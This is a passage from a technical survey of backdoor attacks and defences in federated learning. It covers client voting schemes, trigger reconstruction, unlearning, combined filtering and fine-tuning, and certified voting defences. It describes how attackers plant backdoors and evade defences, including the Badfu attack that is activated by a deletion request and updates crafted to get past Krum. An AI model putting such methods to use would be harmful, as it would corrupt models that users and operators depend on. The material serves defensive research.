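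Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly studied attacks on overall accuracy. Zhang's group also tested Neurotoxin at a much lower malicious share than BackFed's. The server selected 100 clients per round, and 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious, or 0.05%. The backdoor lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary attack. However, the 0.05% share is still five times the limit for model poisoning, and the attacker appeared in 150 chosen rounds, supplying 1% of the updates in each. If the server had instead drawn clients at random from a population with 0.05% malicious phones, an attacker would have appeared in about one round in 20, giving honest clients longer to undo each contribution.

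For phones, the low estimates make clipping look much better than BackFed's main results do, because an attacker who rarely takes part has to rely on the scaled updates that clipping stops. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member is 10% of the clients, so BackFed's repeated attacks are the closer comparison, although its attackers appeared at random.

The number of malicious clients matters less when the attacker optimises the trigger, because one compromised phone receives the current global model whenever the server selects it. The attacker can then search that model for a trigger without poisoning anything.

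## Defences that run on the clients

Unlike most servers, clients have clean data that represent their own users. Honest clients can use these data to test the model and vote on whether to accept it, or they can change their own training to weaken a backdoor. They can also vote on which neurons to prune after training. In networks without a server, they can test their neighbours' models.

### Voting on the combined model

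Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, had clients check each new global model before the server accepted it. The server sends the new model to a random group of clients, along with about 20 recently accepted ones. Each client runs them all on its own labelled data $D$ and records two error rates for every class $y$: the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but get another label, and the share that wrongly get the label $y$. It then calculates how each rate changed from one model $f$ to the next model $f'$:

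$$v_y = \text{err}_{D,y}(f) - \text{err}_{D,y}(f')$$

With ten classes, each pair of consecutive models gives 20 such changes. The client compares the latest 20 with earlier sets using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If the latest set is more isolated than recent ones were on average, the client votes to reject the new model. For example, recent models might each misclassify five or six of a client's 50 car pictures, while the new one misclassifies eleven. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

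The clients judge only the combined model, so the server doesn't have to inspect individual updates. But rejecting that model also discards the honest clients' work. Kabir, Song and colleagues point out in *FLShield* (2023) that an attacker who poisons every round could stop training altogether.

Andreina and colleagues drew ten training clients and ten voters per round from 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. One attacker used model replacement. On CIFAR-10 it planted Bagdasaryan and colleagues' striped-wall backdoor, and no voter held pictures with the trigger. On FEMNIST it relabelled an entire class, which is much easier to notice because it directly raises that class's error rate.

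With a quorum of $q = 5$, the clients caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, though each setting involved at most 15 attacks. They wrongly rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server checked the CIFAR-10 models without the clients, using 1% to 10% of the data, it wrongly rejected 11.4% to 19.3% of clean rounds. The results also depended on the length of the history. With a history of about ten models, the clients missed every FEMNIST attack, and with about 30 they missed up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

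### Malicious voters

Malicious clients can vote too. Suppose $m$ of $n$ voters are malicious and a share $e$ of the honest voters overlook the backdoor. The quorum has to satisfy

$$m < q \le (1-e)(n-m)$$

If $q$ is no larger than $m$, the attackers can veto clean models. If $q$ exceeds the right-hand side, too few honest voters object to block a poisoned one. With ten voters, three of them malicious, any quorum from four to seven works if the honest voters make no mistakes. If four of the seven honest voters overlook the backdoor, only three object and no quorum works. False alarms by honest voters narrow the range further.

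In the worst cases that Andreina and colleagues saw, about half of the voters missed the attack. They estimate that at that miss rate, ten voters could include up to three malicious ones. With their quorum of five, however, five of the seven honest voters would have to object, which is more than the roughly half who noticed the attack in those cases. They did not report tests with lying voters.

### Backdoors that leave ordinary errors unchanged

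Voters who hold correctly labelled examples of a natural trigger, such as striped walls, can catch the backdoor directly. If the trigger is an artificial patch, honest data will not contain it, so voters can only notice the backdoor's side effects on ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 client in these tests had about 50 images per class, so one extra mistake changed that class's error rate by two percentage points, and the client may miss smaller side effects.

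Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot control a backdoor's side effects on data it has never seen. They tested BaFFLe against an attacker who submitted only models that passed the check on its own data. The clients missed 11% of these attacks in one of three data splits and none in the other two. In *CrowdGuard*, however, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found that the constrain-and-scale attack got past BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 and reached an ASR of 80%. Their model was less converged, which may partly explain the difference, but the result shows that a backdoor can succeed without noticeably changing per-class errors.

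### FLShield: judging blends of updates

Kabir and colleagues' FLShield lets the server reject some updates without discarding the whole round. The server builds candidate models from the updates and sends them to the clients that vote on them. In one version, the server groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it builds one candidate per client, made of 25% of that client's update and 75% of a weighted average of updates that point in similar directions.

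Voters report how much each candidate lowers the average loss on each class compared with the old global model. Loss also reflects the model's confidence, so it can change even when no predicted label does. In a label-flipping test, 26% of the malicious candidates passed when voters reported accuracy, and none when they reported loss.

The server removes outlying reports, averages the rest, and scores each candidate by its worst class. For example, a candidate that improves nine classes by 0.03 but worsens cars by 0.05 scores −0.05, although its average improvement is 0.022. The server keeps the better half of the candidates, then clips and averages the corresponding updates. Averaging the blended candidates instead left an attack success rate (ASR) of 51%, because they still contained some malicious material.

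With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, FLShield reduced the attack success rate of a split-trigger attack from 66.3% to 1.7%. The version with groups reduced that of an edge-case attack from 85.7% to 9.2%, close to the 8.7% that remained when the server removed every malicious update. But the server discards half of the candidates even when there is no attacker.

FLShield needs the server to remove outlying reports, because clients that lie when they vote would otherwise defeat it. In a label-flipping test, detection fell from 100% to 10% without this step. With it, detection stayed between 90% and 100%, even when the lying clients knew how the defence worked.

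FLShield can detect a backdoor without triggered data because poisoned examples replace clean ones in the attacker's training, so the attacker's update improves the main task less. In the split-trigger test, attackers could avoid detection by poisoning fewer than eight images in each batch of 64, but the backdoor then failed even under plain averaging. This may not hold for triggers such as A3FL's, which can work on an unpoisoned model. Kabir and colleagues did not test such triggers. Li and colleagues disguised malicious updates as ones with privacy noise and defeated six defences, including FLShield, with an average attack success rate of 90.3%.

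### CrowdGuard: inspecting hidden layers

With CrowdGuard, every client examines the other clients' individual models. It runs its own data through each model and measures how far each layer's output differs from the same layer's output in the global model. It divides these distances by those for its own model, which it trusts, and reduces the results to one number per model. If statistical tests detect abnormal numbers, the client splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as suspicious, and repeats the process on the rest until the tests detect nothing abnormal.

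CrowdGuard's server groups the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters and adopts the most common list in the larger cluster. Simple majority voting on each model can fail when 9 of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything. If one of the 11 honest clients overlooks a poisoned model, only 10 clients vote against it, which is not a majority. When Rieger and colleagues simulated one such mistake, simple majority voting caught 88.9% of the poisoned models and CrowdGuard caught all of them.

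CrowdGuard correctly identified every malicious and every honest model in almost all tests, including one in which 49 of 100 clients were malicious. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor in every layer without weakening it. Their evidence comes from two image datasets and does not include optimised triggers.

### What voters can learn from the models

A client's update can reveal its training data, so sending updates to other clients creates a new privacy risk. CrowdGuard's voters run the check inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read. This keeps the models secret, but the owner still chooses which data to supply and so can still distort the vote. Rieger and colleagues assume that the enclave is secure, although researchers have extracted keys and data from enclaves.

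FLShield relies on blending instead. When Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the blends, the results were unrecognisable. This is evidence that blending protects against the attack they tried, but it doesn't prove that better attacks would fail.

### FLIP: training against reconstructed triggers

Honest clients can also counteract a backdoor through their own updates. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, had them search for small patches that make the current model give a wrong answer. The client looks for a mask $m$, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern $\delta$:

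$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta, \qquad \min_{m,\delta}\; \ell(f(x'), t) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

As in A3FL's search, $\ell$ is the loss on a stamped image $x'$ for the target label $t$. The last term keeps the patch small. The client then adds the patch to its own images, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them. After averaging, this training works against the attackers' training. The deployed model also outputs no label for an input when its confidence is low.

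For models with a single layer of weights, FLIP guarantees that the ASR falls and accuracy stays similar if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. Clients cannot check this condition because they do not know the real trigger. The paper covers only fixed patches. In experiments with deeper networks, FLIP reduced the ASR to about 15% in persistent attacks, while most other defences left it at 100%.

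*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested FLIP on CIFAR-10. With unevenly divided data, FLIP limited a fixed patch to an average ASR of 4.4% over the last 20 rounds, but A3FL still reached 100%. With evenly divided data, the fixed patch averaged 10.3% but peaked at 94.8%, so the outcome could depend on when training stopped.

### FL-WBC: disturbing weights that honest training leaves alone

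FL-WBC, from Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), targets what remains after an attack. Let $\delta$ now be the change that an attack made to the weights. In simplified form, one step of honest training turns it into

$$\delta^{\text{next}} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $H$, the Hessian matrix, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 1, each step removes 10% of the attacker's change, and only 12% is left after 20 steps. If the curvature is zero, the whole change remains. Neurotoxin exploits something similar by using weights that honest clients barely change.

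In one defence, honest clients add random noise during training to weights whose gradient hardly changes between steps. On clothing images and CIFAR-10, this removed the attack's effect within one round for IID data and within five for non-IID data, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacks tested made the model misclassify particular images without a trigger. The method's designers argue that their analysis extends to backdoors. However, an attacker who returns every round could keep restoring the effect.

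### Lockdown and FedBAP

Lockdown (2023) restricts training to separate subsets of the network's weights and uses pruning to isolate malicious ones. Yan and colleagues say it reduces computation, but they did not test it.

In FedBAP, clients search for small patches, and the server combines the masks marking their positions into one shared location. Each client then finds a pattern for that location that changes the network's internal representation as much as possible, and trains on correctly labelled images stamped with the pattern. The server increases the weight of this training as the loss on these images falls.

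On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 10% malicious clients, FedBAP reduced A3FL's average ASR from 100% to 2.4%. In a test with a fixed-patch attack, removing the adaptive weight raised the ASR from 1.6% to 97.3%, but replacing the optimised pattern with a random one raised it only to 2.3%. This suggests that the optimised pattern is not essential, although Yan and colleagues say every part of the method is. With 40% malicious clients, they had to increase the adjustment step to stop A3FL, and a still larger step lowered accuracy. In practice, an operator would have to choose the step size without knowing the attack.

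FedBAP also had higher accuracy than plain averaging in the fixed-patch test, 90.0% against 85.8%. Once the defence started, its clients made 12 passes through their data per round instead of two, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

### The cost for phones and hospitals

| Method | Main work for a participating client |
|---|---|
| BaFFLe | Download about 200 MB of earlier models and test them |
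| FLShield | Test candidate models and report a number for each class |
| CrowdGuard | Test every selected client's model in an enclave (29.5 seconds for 20 models) |
| FLIP | Search for triggers, then train on stamped images |
| FL-WBC | Generate random noise for the weights at each training step |
| Lockdown | Train only part of the network |
| FedBAP | Make 1,100 passes through the data once, then 12 per round instead of two |

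A hospital with a modern server could probably run any of these defences. CrowdGuard was designed for such organisations, and its running time was measured on a server with 128 GB of protected memory. But if a server selected 1,000 phones and each model took up 10 MB, every phone would have to download 10 GB. Choosing fewer voters reduces the total amount downloaded, but a small random group is more likely to have a malicious majority.

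FL-WBC suits phones better because it adds little work to ordinary training. FLIP saves time by storing earlier search results on each client, but this doesn't help a phone that takes part only once. FedBAP's search is even harder to justify on a phone. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, a client would ordinarily make about 40 passes through its data over the whole of training, and the search alone takes about 27 times as many.

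Keyboards pose a further problem because FedBAP's clients search for a mask for every possible target class, using 100 passes per class. A keyboard model that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need a million passes.

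## Removing a backdoor from the trained model

A defender who fails to keep a backdoor out during training can still try to remove it afterwards. The usual methods, such as pruning inactive neurons or training the model further, need clean data that a federated server seldom has. The server can get help from the clients, but some of them may be malicious.

### Pruning with the clients' help

A backdoor often relies on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. Wu and colleagues had the clients find these neurons. Each client runs its own data through the network and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. The clients then vote instead of sending these averages to the server, because the averages could reveal something about their data and an attacker could exaggerate them.

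In a ranking vote, each client orders the neurons from least to most active, and the server averages the positions. In a majority vote, the server sets the share of neurons to prune, and each client votes to keep or prune each neuron. Suppose nine honest clients rank a backdoor neuron third out of 50, and the attacker ranks it 50th. Its average position is 7.7, so the server still prunes it early. In a majority vote, the nine honest clients would outvote the attacker.

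The server removes neurons in the resulting order until accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. If the server has no validation set, the clients report accuracy on their own data.

Pruning alone usually failed. In tests on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of true digit and target digit. The ranking vote brought the attack success rate below 10% in five cases, and the majority vote did so in seven. In the others, the rate stayed above 97% because the backdoor shared neurons with the main task.

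They therefore added a step that removes extreme weights. A backdoor has to outweigh all the features that point to the correct label, which may require unusually large weights. The server calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the pruned layer and sets any weight outside $\mu \pm c\sigma$ to zero. It starts with a large $c$ and lowers it until accuracy falls. In a small network with 16 neurons in that layer, this step alone reduced the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2%. The step was not enough by itself in a network with 50 such neurons, perhaps because the backdoor could use many spare neurons with ordinary weights.

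Pruning also lowers accuracy, so the clients train the pruned network for about ten more rounds. Because the attacker takes part in this fine-tuning and strengthens the backdoor again, the server adjusts the extreme weights afterwards. The table gives average accuracy, followed by average ASR, for the full procedure with and without fine-tuning.

| Data | Before repair | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
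|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.3% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 8.4% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
| Clothing | 88.1% / 99.7% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4% / 87.6% | 71.0% / 13.0% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy by half a percentage point but more than doubled the attack success rate. Four of the ten clients in that test were malicious, so attackers supplied 40% of the updates meant to repair the model.

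Wu and colleagues also considered attackers who falsify their rankings, train the backdoor into neurons that the server will keep, or remove their own extreme weights. They report that these tactics made little difference when 10% of clients were malicious, but give no figures.

### Erasing a known attacker's contribution

A server that identifies an attacker after many rounds can try to undo what that client contributed. Researchers call this federated unlearning, and they developed it mainly for clients who withdraw their data under privacy laws. Retraining from scratch without the client is the most reliable method, but it takes as much time and computation as the original training.

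A method that takes fewer resources is to subtract the client's updates from the final model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a version in which the server subtracts the updates, then repairs the resulting damage by knowledge distillation, training the model to reproduce the old global model's outputs on a separate set of data. These data contain no triggers, so the repaired model isn't trained on examples of the backdoor.

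The model needs repair after the attacker's updates are subtracted because those updates also influenced the other clients' later updates. Suppose the attacker raises a weight from 0 to 1.0, and honest clients then bring it back down to 0.6. Subtracting the attacker's 1.0 leaves the weight at −0.4, although it would have stayed at 0 without the attack. Subtraction also requires the server to keep every client's update from every round, since it does not know in advance who will turn out to be malicious.

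Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, avoid storing a history by having the departing client reverse its own training. The client $i$ first estimates the average of the other $N-1$ clients' models, $w_{\text{ref}}$, by removing its own last model from the global one. It then raises the loss $F_i$ on its own data, step by step:

$$w \leftarrow P\big(w + \eta\,\nabla F_i(w)\big)$$

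$\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ keeps the model within a fixed distance of $w_{\text{ref}}$. Without this limit, the loss could grow indefinitely and the model would become useless. The remaining clients then train the resulting model for a few rounds. In a test with five clients on handwritten digits, one round of this training gave 95.3% accuracy and an ASR of 11.4%, while retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well. Across all the backdoor tests, the method needed up to 24 times less communication than retraining.

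These tests used a backdoor only to measure how much the model had forgotten, and the client cooperated, which a malicious client has no reason to do. A malicious client could even use the procedure to replace the whole global model without scaling its update, because the server adopts the model the client returns without averaging. *FedQUIT* (2024) describes a distillation method that needs neither stored updates nor public data, but it also runs on the departing client.

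*FedRecover* (2022) instead replays the training without the attacker, using the server's records to estimate what the honest clients would have sent. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedUP* that the method adjusts each stored update for the difference between the original global model and the replayed one, much as FLDetector predicts a client's next update from its last. The estimates are approximate, so the server requests real updates from the clients at the start, at the end and at intervals in between.

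The records take up a terabyte if 100 clients each send a 10 MB update in each of 1,000 rounds. Anyone who steals them could also try to reconstruct the clients' data. *Federated Unlearning* (2020) introduced FedEraser, which saves space by keeping updates only at regular intervals. The remaining clients then do some new training so that the server can correct the stored updates before reapplying them.

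### FedUP: pruning where attackers and honest clients disagree

FedUP needs only the models from the latest round. The server averages the honest clients' models and the detected attackers' models separately, and gives each weight the score

$$s_j = (\bar w^{\text{mal}}_j - \bar w^{\text{hon}}_j)^2 \cdot |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight's value in the previous global model. It sets the highest-scoring weights in each layer of the honest average to zero, and the honest clients retrain the result. For example, if both groups disagree by 0.2 about two weights whose global values are 0.40 and 0.05, the scores are 0.016 and 0.002, so the server prunes the first. (The paper describes the last factor as the weight's magnitude, but its algorithm omits the absolute value and would therefore rank all negative weights last.)

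Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP against a white-square trigger on CIFAR-10, with 30–45% of clients malicious. It reduced the attack success rate from 73–93% to 2–5%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. When they excluded the attackers without pruning, ten rounds of honest training did not fully remove the backdoor.

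These are best-case results because they use the pruning rate that worked best in each setting, which was 10% to 12% of weights when clients' data were similar and 3% to 5% when the data differed. A real server could not find this rate by measuring the attack success rate. Romandini and colleagues suggest estimating the pruning rate from how similar the honest clients' models are.

FedUP also requires that a detector has already identified the attackers and that they are active in the latest round. If a client planted a backdoor once and never returned, the server would have no malicious model to compare. Wrongly removing an honest client does less harm. Overall accuracy recovered to within two points in two to five rounds, but accuracy on that client's own data fell by 5 to 15 points. An attacker might also try to disrupt training by triggering unlearning repeatedly, so FedUP sets a minimum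 number of rounds between removals.

| Method | What has to be stored | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Nothing | All the honest clients, for a full training run |
| Subtraction and distillation | Every client's update from every round | Extra data on the server |
| Projected gradient ascent (Halimi and colleagues) | The departing client's last model, on that client | The departing client's cooperation |
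| FedEraser | Every client's update at regular intervals | New training by the remaining clients |
| FedRecover | Every client's update from every round, with the global models | Occasional real updates from the remaining clients |
| FedUP | All clients' models from the latest round | Correct detection and a few recovery rounds |

In a test without attackers, FedUP needed 2.7 MB of storage and three recovery rounds, while FedEraser needed 54 MB and 20 rounds.

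### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

Unlearning can also create a backdoor. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious client trains on two sets of triggered images, one with the attacker's target label and the other, called camouflage, with the correct labels. The camouflage teaches the model to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor stays mostly inactive. After training, the client asks the server to delete the camouflage images. The request looks legitimate because the client did train on them.

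With five clients and a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 21.6% before the request. It rose to 99.3% when the server retrained from scratch without the camouflage and to 90.8% with FedEraser. More exact unlearning helped the attacker because it removed the camouflage more completely. Accuracy fell by less than two points, and deleting an honest client's data did not activate the backdoor.

Retraining without the camouflage is the same as ordinary training on a poisoned data set, so a defence that stops ordinary poisoning should also stop this attack at that stage. The median and the trimmed mean failed to do so on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was about 7% before the deletion request but rose to 96.3% with the median and 77.0% with the trimmed mean afterwards. The conditions favoured the attacker, who was one of only five clients and was assumed to hold mostly images of the target class. A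 server could also delete everything the client contributed instead of only the images it named, which would remove the poisoned images but also any useful data.

### Hammer and Anvil

Filtering updates and repairing the model have opposite weaknesses, according to *Hammer and Anvil*, the 2025 paper in which Fenaux and colleagues tested clipping with one malicious client among 20. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average updates that honest and malicious clients are expected to send:

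$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert$$

Outlier detection and robust aggregation (the "anvil") work against malicious updates that differ greatly from honest ones. Any such rule that lets the model learn has to accept honest updates, so it also accepts malicious ones that are close enough to them. Removal methods such as fine-tuning (the "hammer") work against these smaller deviations. A backdoor that has changed the weights a lot takes more training to remove, and on a small data set that much training also damages the main task.

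Suppose the anvil stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$ and the hammer removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1 = 3$ and $\delta_2 = 2$, an attacker can avoid both by choosing $\delta = 2.5$. If $\delta_2 = 4$ instead, the ranges overlap and no backdoor survives. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences overlaps in this way.

In super-fine-tuning, the defender trains the model on clean data to remove a backdoor, using a learning rate that starts very high. In federated models, this often made the gradients grow until they destroyed the weights, so clipped super-fine-tuning limits the length of each gradient. The server trains for 100 passes through its data and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on clean inputs.

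Their attacker has full information. It knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and it sees every honest update before sending its own. Against Krum, for instance, the malicious clients all send the same update, a mixture of the average malicious update $\bar\Delta_m$ and the average honest one $\bar\Delta_h$:

$$\Delta' = \alpha\,\bar\Delta_m + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\Delta_h$$

The attacker simulates Krum to find the largest $\alpha$ at which the server would still choose this update. Against Multi-Metrics, a detector that combines three distance measures, the attacker trains its updates to look more normal and to make the honest ones look more suspicious. Against fine-tuning alone, the attacker scales up its updates so that the backdoor is too strong to remove safely. One malicious client was enough for an attack success rate of 87.5%.

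Fenaux and colleagues write that their attacks break 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. They designed attacks for all 13 but tested them against only seven, and expected the other six to fail for similar reasons. The untested six include AlignIns and Wu and colleagues' combination of pruning and fine-tuning, so the evidence that the attacks break those two methods is weaker.

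The next table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence on CIFAR-10 (that is, to reach an attack success rate, or ASR, of at least 50%). The last two columns give results for the combined defence at its breaking point, or with eight malicious clients if it did not break. Median of means takes the median of group averages, and the repeated version averages ten such medians.

| First defence | Clients needed alone | Clients needed with fine-tuning added | ASR | Accuracy |
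|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three combinations remained unbroken with 40% of clients malicious, a large improvement on FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics alone. But "unbroken" is a generous description of the combination with Multi-Metrics, which let more than a third of triggered images through. All three also lowered accuracy, by between 5 and 10 points from the 84.6% that an undefended model reached under the same attack. Against older attacks, including Neurotoxin and split triggers, all three held the ASR to about 4% or less, except that model replacement reached 21.7% against the combination with Krum.

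### Do the two ranges really overlap?

The hammer needs clean data on the server, whereas Wu and colleagues designed their method to work without it. Fenaux and colleagues consider 1% to 4% of the total training data realistic, and they used 2,000 images, or 4%, in their main tests. If 20 clients hold equal shares of the data, 4% is slightly less than one client's share, so a trusted client could supply it. With 1,000 clients, it would be the data of 40. A keyboard company might have to collect the kind of private text that federated learning is meant to leave on phones.

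The theory also assumes that all clients and the server draw their data from the same source. When honest clients' data differ, their updates lie further apart, so the anvil has to tolerate larger deviations and covers a smaller range. The three combinations still worked in a test with uneven data on CIFAR-10, with ASRs between 12.6% and 37.9% and accuracy between 70.1% and 74.3%. That test covered only one degree of unevenness and reported only overall accuracy. Fine-tuning on typical data could erase what the model had learned from a hospital with unusual data without much effect on overall accuracy.

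The conjecture describes an attack by a single number, the size of its deviation from the honest average. But two updates can deviate equally and change different weights, and one backdoor may be much harder to remove than the other. Neurotoxin, for example, hides the backdoor in weights that honest training barely changes, and fine-tuning on clean data may barely change them either. Neurotoxin failed in these tests, but Fenaux and colleagues did not build an attack that both imitates honest updates and trains against simulated fine-tuning. They argue that the best attack on the anvil must also be the best attack on the combination, which is true only if the size of the deviation is all that matters.

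They also did not test optimised triggers such as those of A3FL and IBA. Because these triggers can work on an unpoisoned model, they may still work after fine-tuning has removed all effects of the attacker's updates.

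## Certified guarantees against a bounded number of malicious clients

Many defences that worked in their designers' own tests failed against later attacks. A certificate is a proof that a defence will hold against any attack within a stated limit, usually a maximum number of malicious clients. Convergence theorems for robust aggregation bound the model's error or average loss, but they don't guarantee the label it gives to a particular input.

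Some inputs tolerate more malicious clients than others. Let $F$ be the model trained without attackers and $m^\star(x)$ the largest number of malicious clients that provably cannot change its answer to $x$. Certified accuracy at $m$ clients is then

$$\text{CA}(m) = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in D : F(x) = y \text{ and } m^\star(x) \ge m\}}{|D|}$$

If CA(20) is 88%, the model classifies at least 88% of the test inputs correctly under any attack by up to 20 clients. This guarantee assumes that the server is honest.

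The certificate guarantees that the attacked model gives the same answer a clean model would give to the same input, such as a stop sign with a Post-it on it. A small fixed patch rarely changes a clean model's answer, so certified accuracy is about the same with and without the patch. An optimised trigger such as A3FL's can fool even a clean model, and the certificate does not prevent this.

### One vote per group of clients

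*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains a certificate by training many separate models and taking a vote. In the version called FLCert-D, the server uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each client's user ID into a group number, so every client belongs to exactly one group. Each group trains its own model by FedAvg or another rule, with fixed random seeds so that the same clients always produce the same model. To classify an input, the server returns the label that gets the most votes from the models. If labels tie, it returns the one that comes first in a fixed order.

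A malicious client may control its own group's model completely, but it has no effect on the other groups. Suppose that without an attack, $n_y$ models vote for the winning label $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$. At worst, each malicious client is in a different group that voted for $y$ and switches that group's vote to $z$. After $m$ such switches, $y$ has $n_y - m$ votes and $z$ has $n_z + m$, so the lead has shrunk by $2m$. The winner therefore stays the same for up to

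$$m^\star = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $t$ is 1 if $z$ comes before $y$ in the tie order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 500 models cast 320 votes for "seven", 100 for "one" and 80 for other digits. With 110 malicious clients, 110 votes could switch from "seven" to "one", leaving the two tied at 210. If ties are broken in the usual order of digits, "one" wins, so the input tolerates only 109 malicious clients. It would tolerate 110 if ties went to "seven".

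A real attack would usually do less damage than the formula allows. If hashing spreads 110 malicious clients at random over 500 groups, they reach only about 99 different groups, because some land in the same group. But Cao and colleagues prove that the guarantee cannot cover a larger number of malicious clients without further assumptions about how the groups train.

The server can use this result without knowing the clean vote, because replacing $m$ malicious clients with honest ones also changes at most $m$ votes. If the server observes 320 votes to 100 after training and at most 109 clients are malicious, a clean set of models would have given the same answer.

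### Random groups and a small chance of error

An earlier version, from Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trains each model on $k$ clients drawn at random from all $n$. A client can then belong to several groups. *FLCert* calls this version FLCert-P. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

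$$s = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

At worst, all these groups switch from $y$ to $z$, so the answer is safe if the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2s$. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, $s$ is 18.4%. The winner therefore needs a lead of more than 36.7 percentage points, such as 70% to 30%.

The shares in this rule are calculated over all possible groups of clients, and there are usually too many groups to train a model on each. Even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. The server instead trains a sample of models, typically 500, and uses their votes to calculate a lower bound on the winner's true share. It assumes the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. If the bound does not exceed one half, the server gives no answer for that input.

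The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on a sample of models. With the usual setting, the chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong is at most one in 1,000. For 10,000 test images, the server must therefore limit the error chance to one in ten million per image, which makes the lower bounds conservative. For example, if all 500 models agree, the lower bound on the winning label's share is only 96.8%.

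### Results on digits and harder data

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the 2021 method reached a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. It used 500 models, each trained on a group of ten clients, and the images were divided evenly among clients. When the data were very uneven, certified accuracy was still 83% with ten malicious clients. In the main tests, on moderately uneven data, certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients, because under the formula even a unanimous vote of these 500 models certifies against at most 60.

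Smaller groups are less likely to contain an attacker. With 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, FLCert-D with 500 groups of about two clients each reached 81% on MNIST when the data were divided evenly and 74% when they were divided unevenly. FLCert-P with groups of two certified fewer inputs than FLCert-D when there were few attackers, because it has to estimate the vote shares, but it certified more when there were many.

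MNIST is an easy task that a model can learn from few examples. Cao and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, Reddit posts, and HAR, a set of sensor readings from 30 people's phones, with far fewer groups or far more clients per group. FLCert-D cannot tolerate more malicious clients than half the number of groups, even if every model agrees. The table gives this limit for each set-up.

| Data | Clients | Groups | Highest possible number of tolerated clients | Share of all clients |
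|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| HAR | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.3% |

FLCert-P could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client on CIFAR-10 or HAR, because 15 or 20 votes are too small a sample. Even if all 15 models agree on HAR, the lower bound on the winning label's share is only about 37%. When the server instead trained 500 models, each on a pair of users, certified accuracy stayed above zero with up to eight of the 30 users malicious. Nine malicious users would appear in 52% of all pairs, so no certificate could cover them.

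The ceiling on malicious clients makes FLCert-D hard to apply to phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit allows 100,000 malicious phones on a keyboard with a billion installations. FLCert-D would need at least 200,000 separate models to tolerate that many, even with unanimous votes.

### What voting costs

Training many models need not take more work from the clients than training one. In FLCert-D, each client trains for only one group, and a small group's model converges quickly. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues limited the work per client to that of training a single model for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each round. FLCert-D then reached a certified accuracy of 73% against 100 malicious clients, close to the 74% it reached with longer training.

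The larger overhead comes when the models are in use, since every prediction requires all of them. If each takes up 10 MB, 500 models need 5 GB, which is a lot for a keyboard app. The server could run the models instead, but then users would have to send it their inputs. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel.

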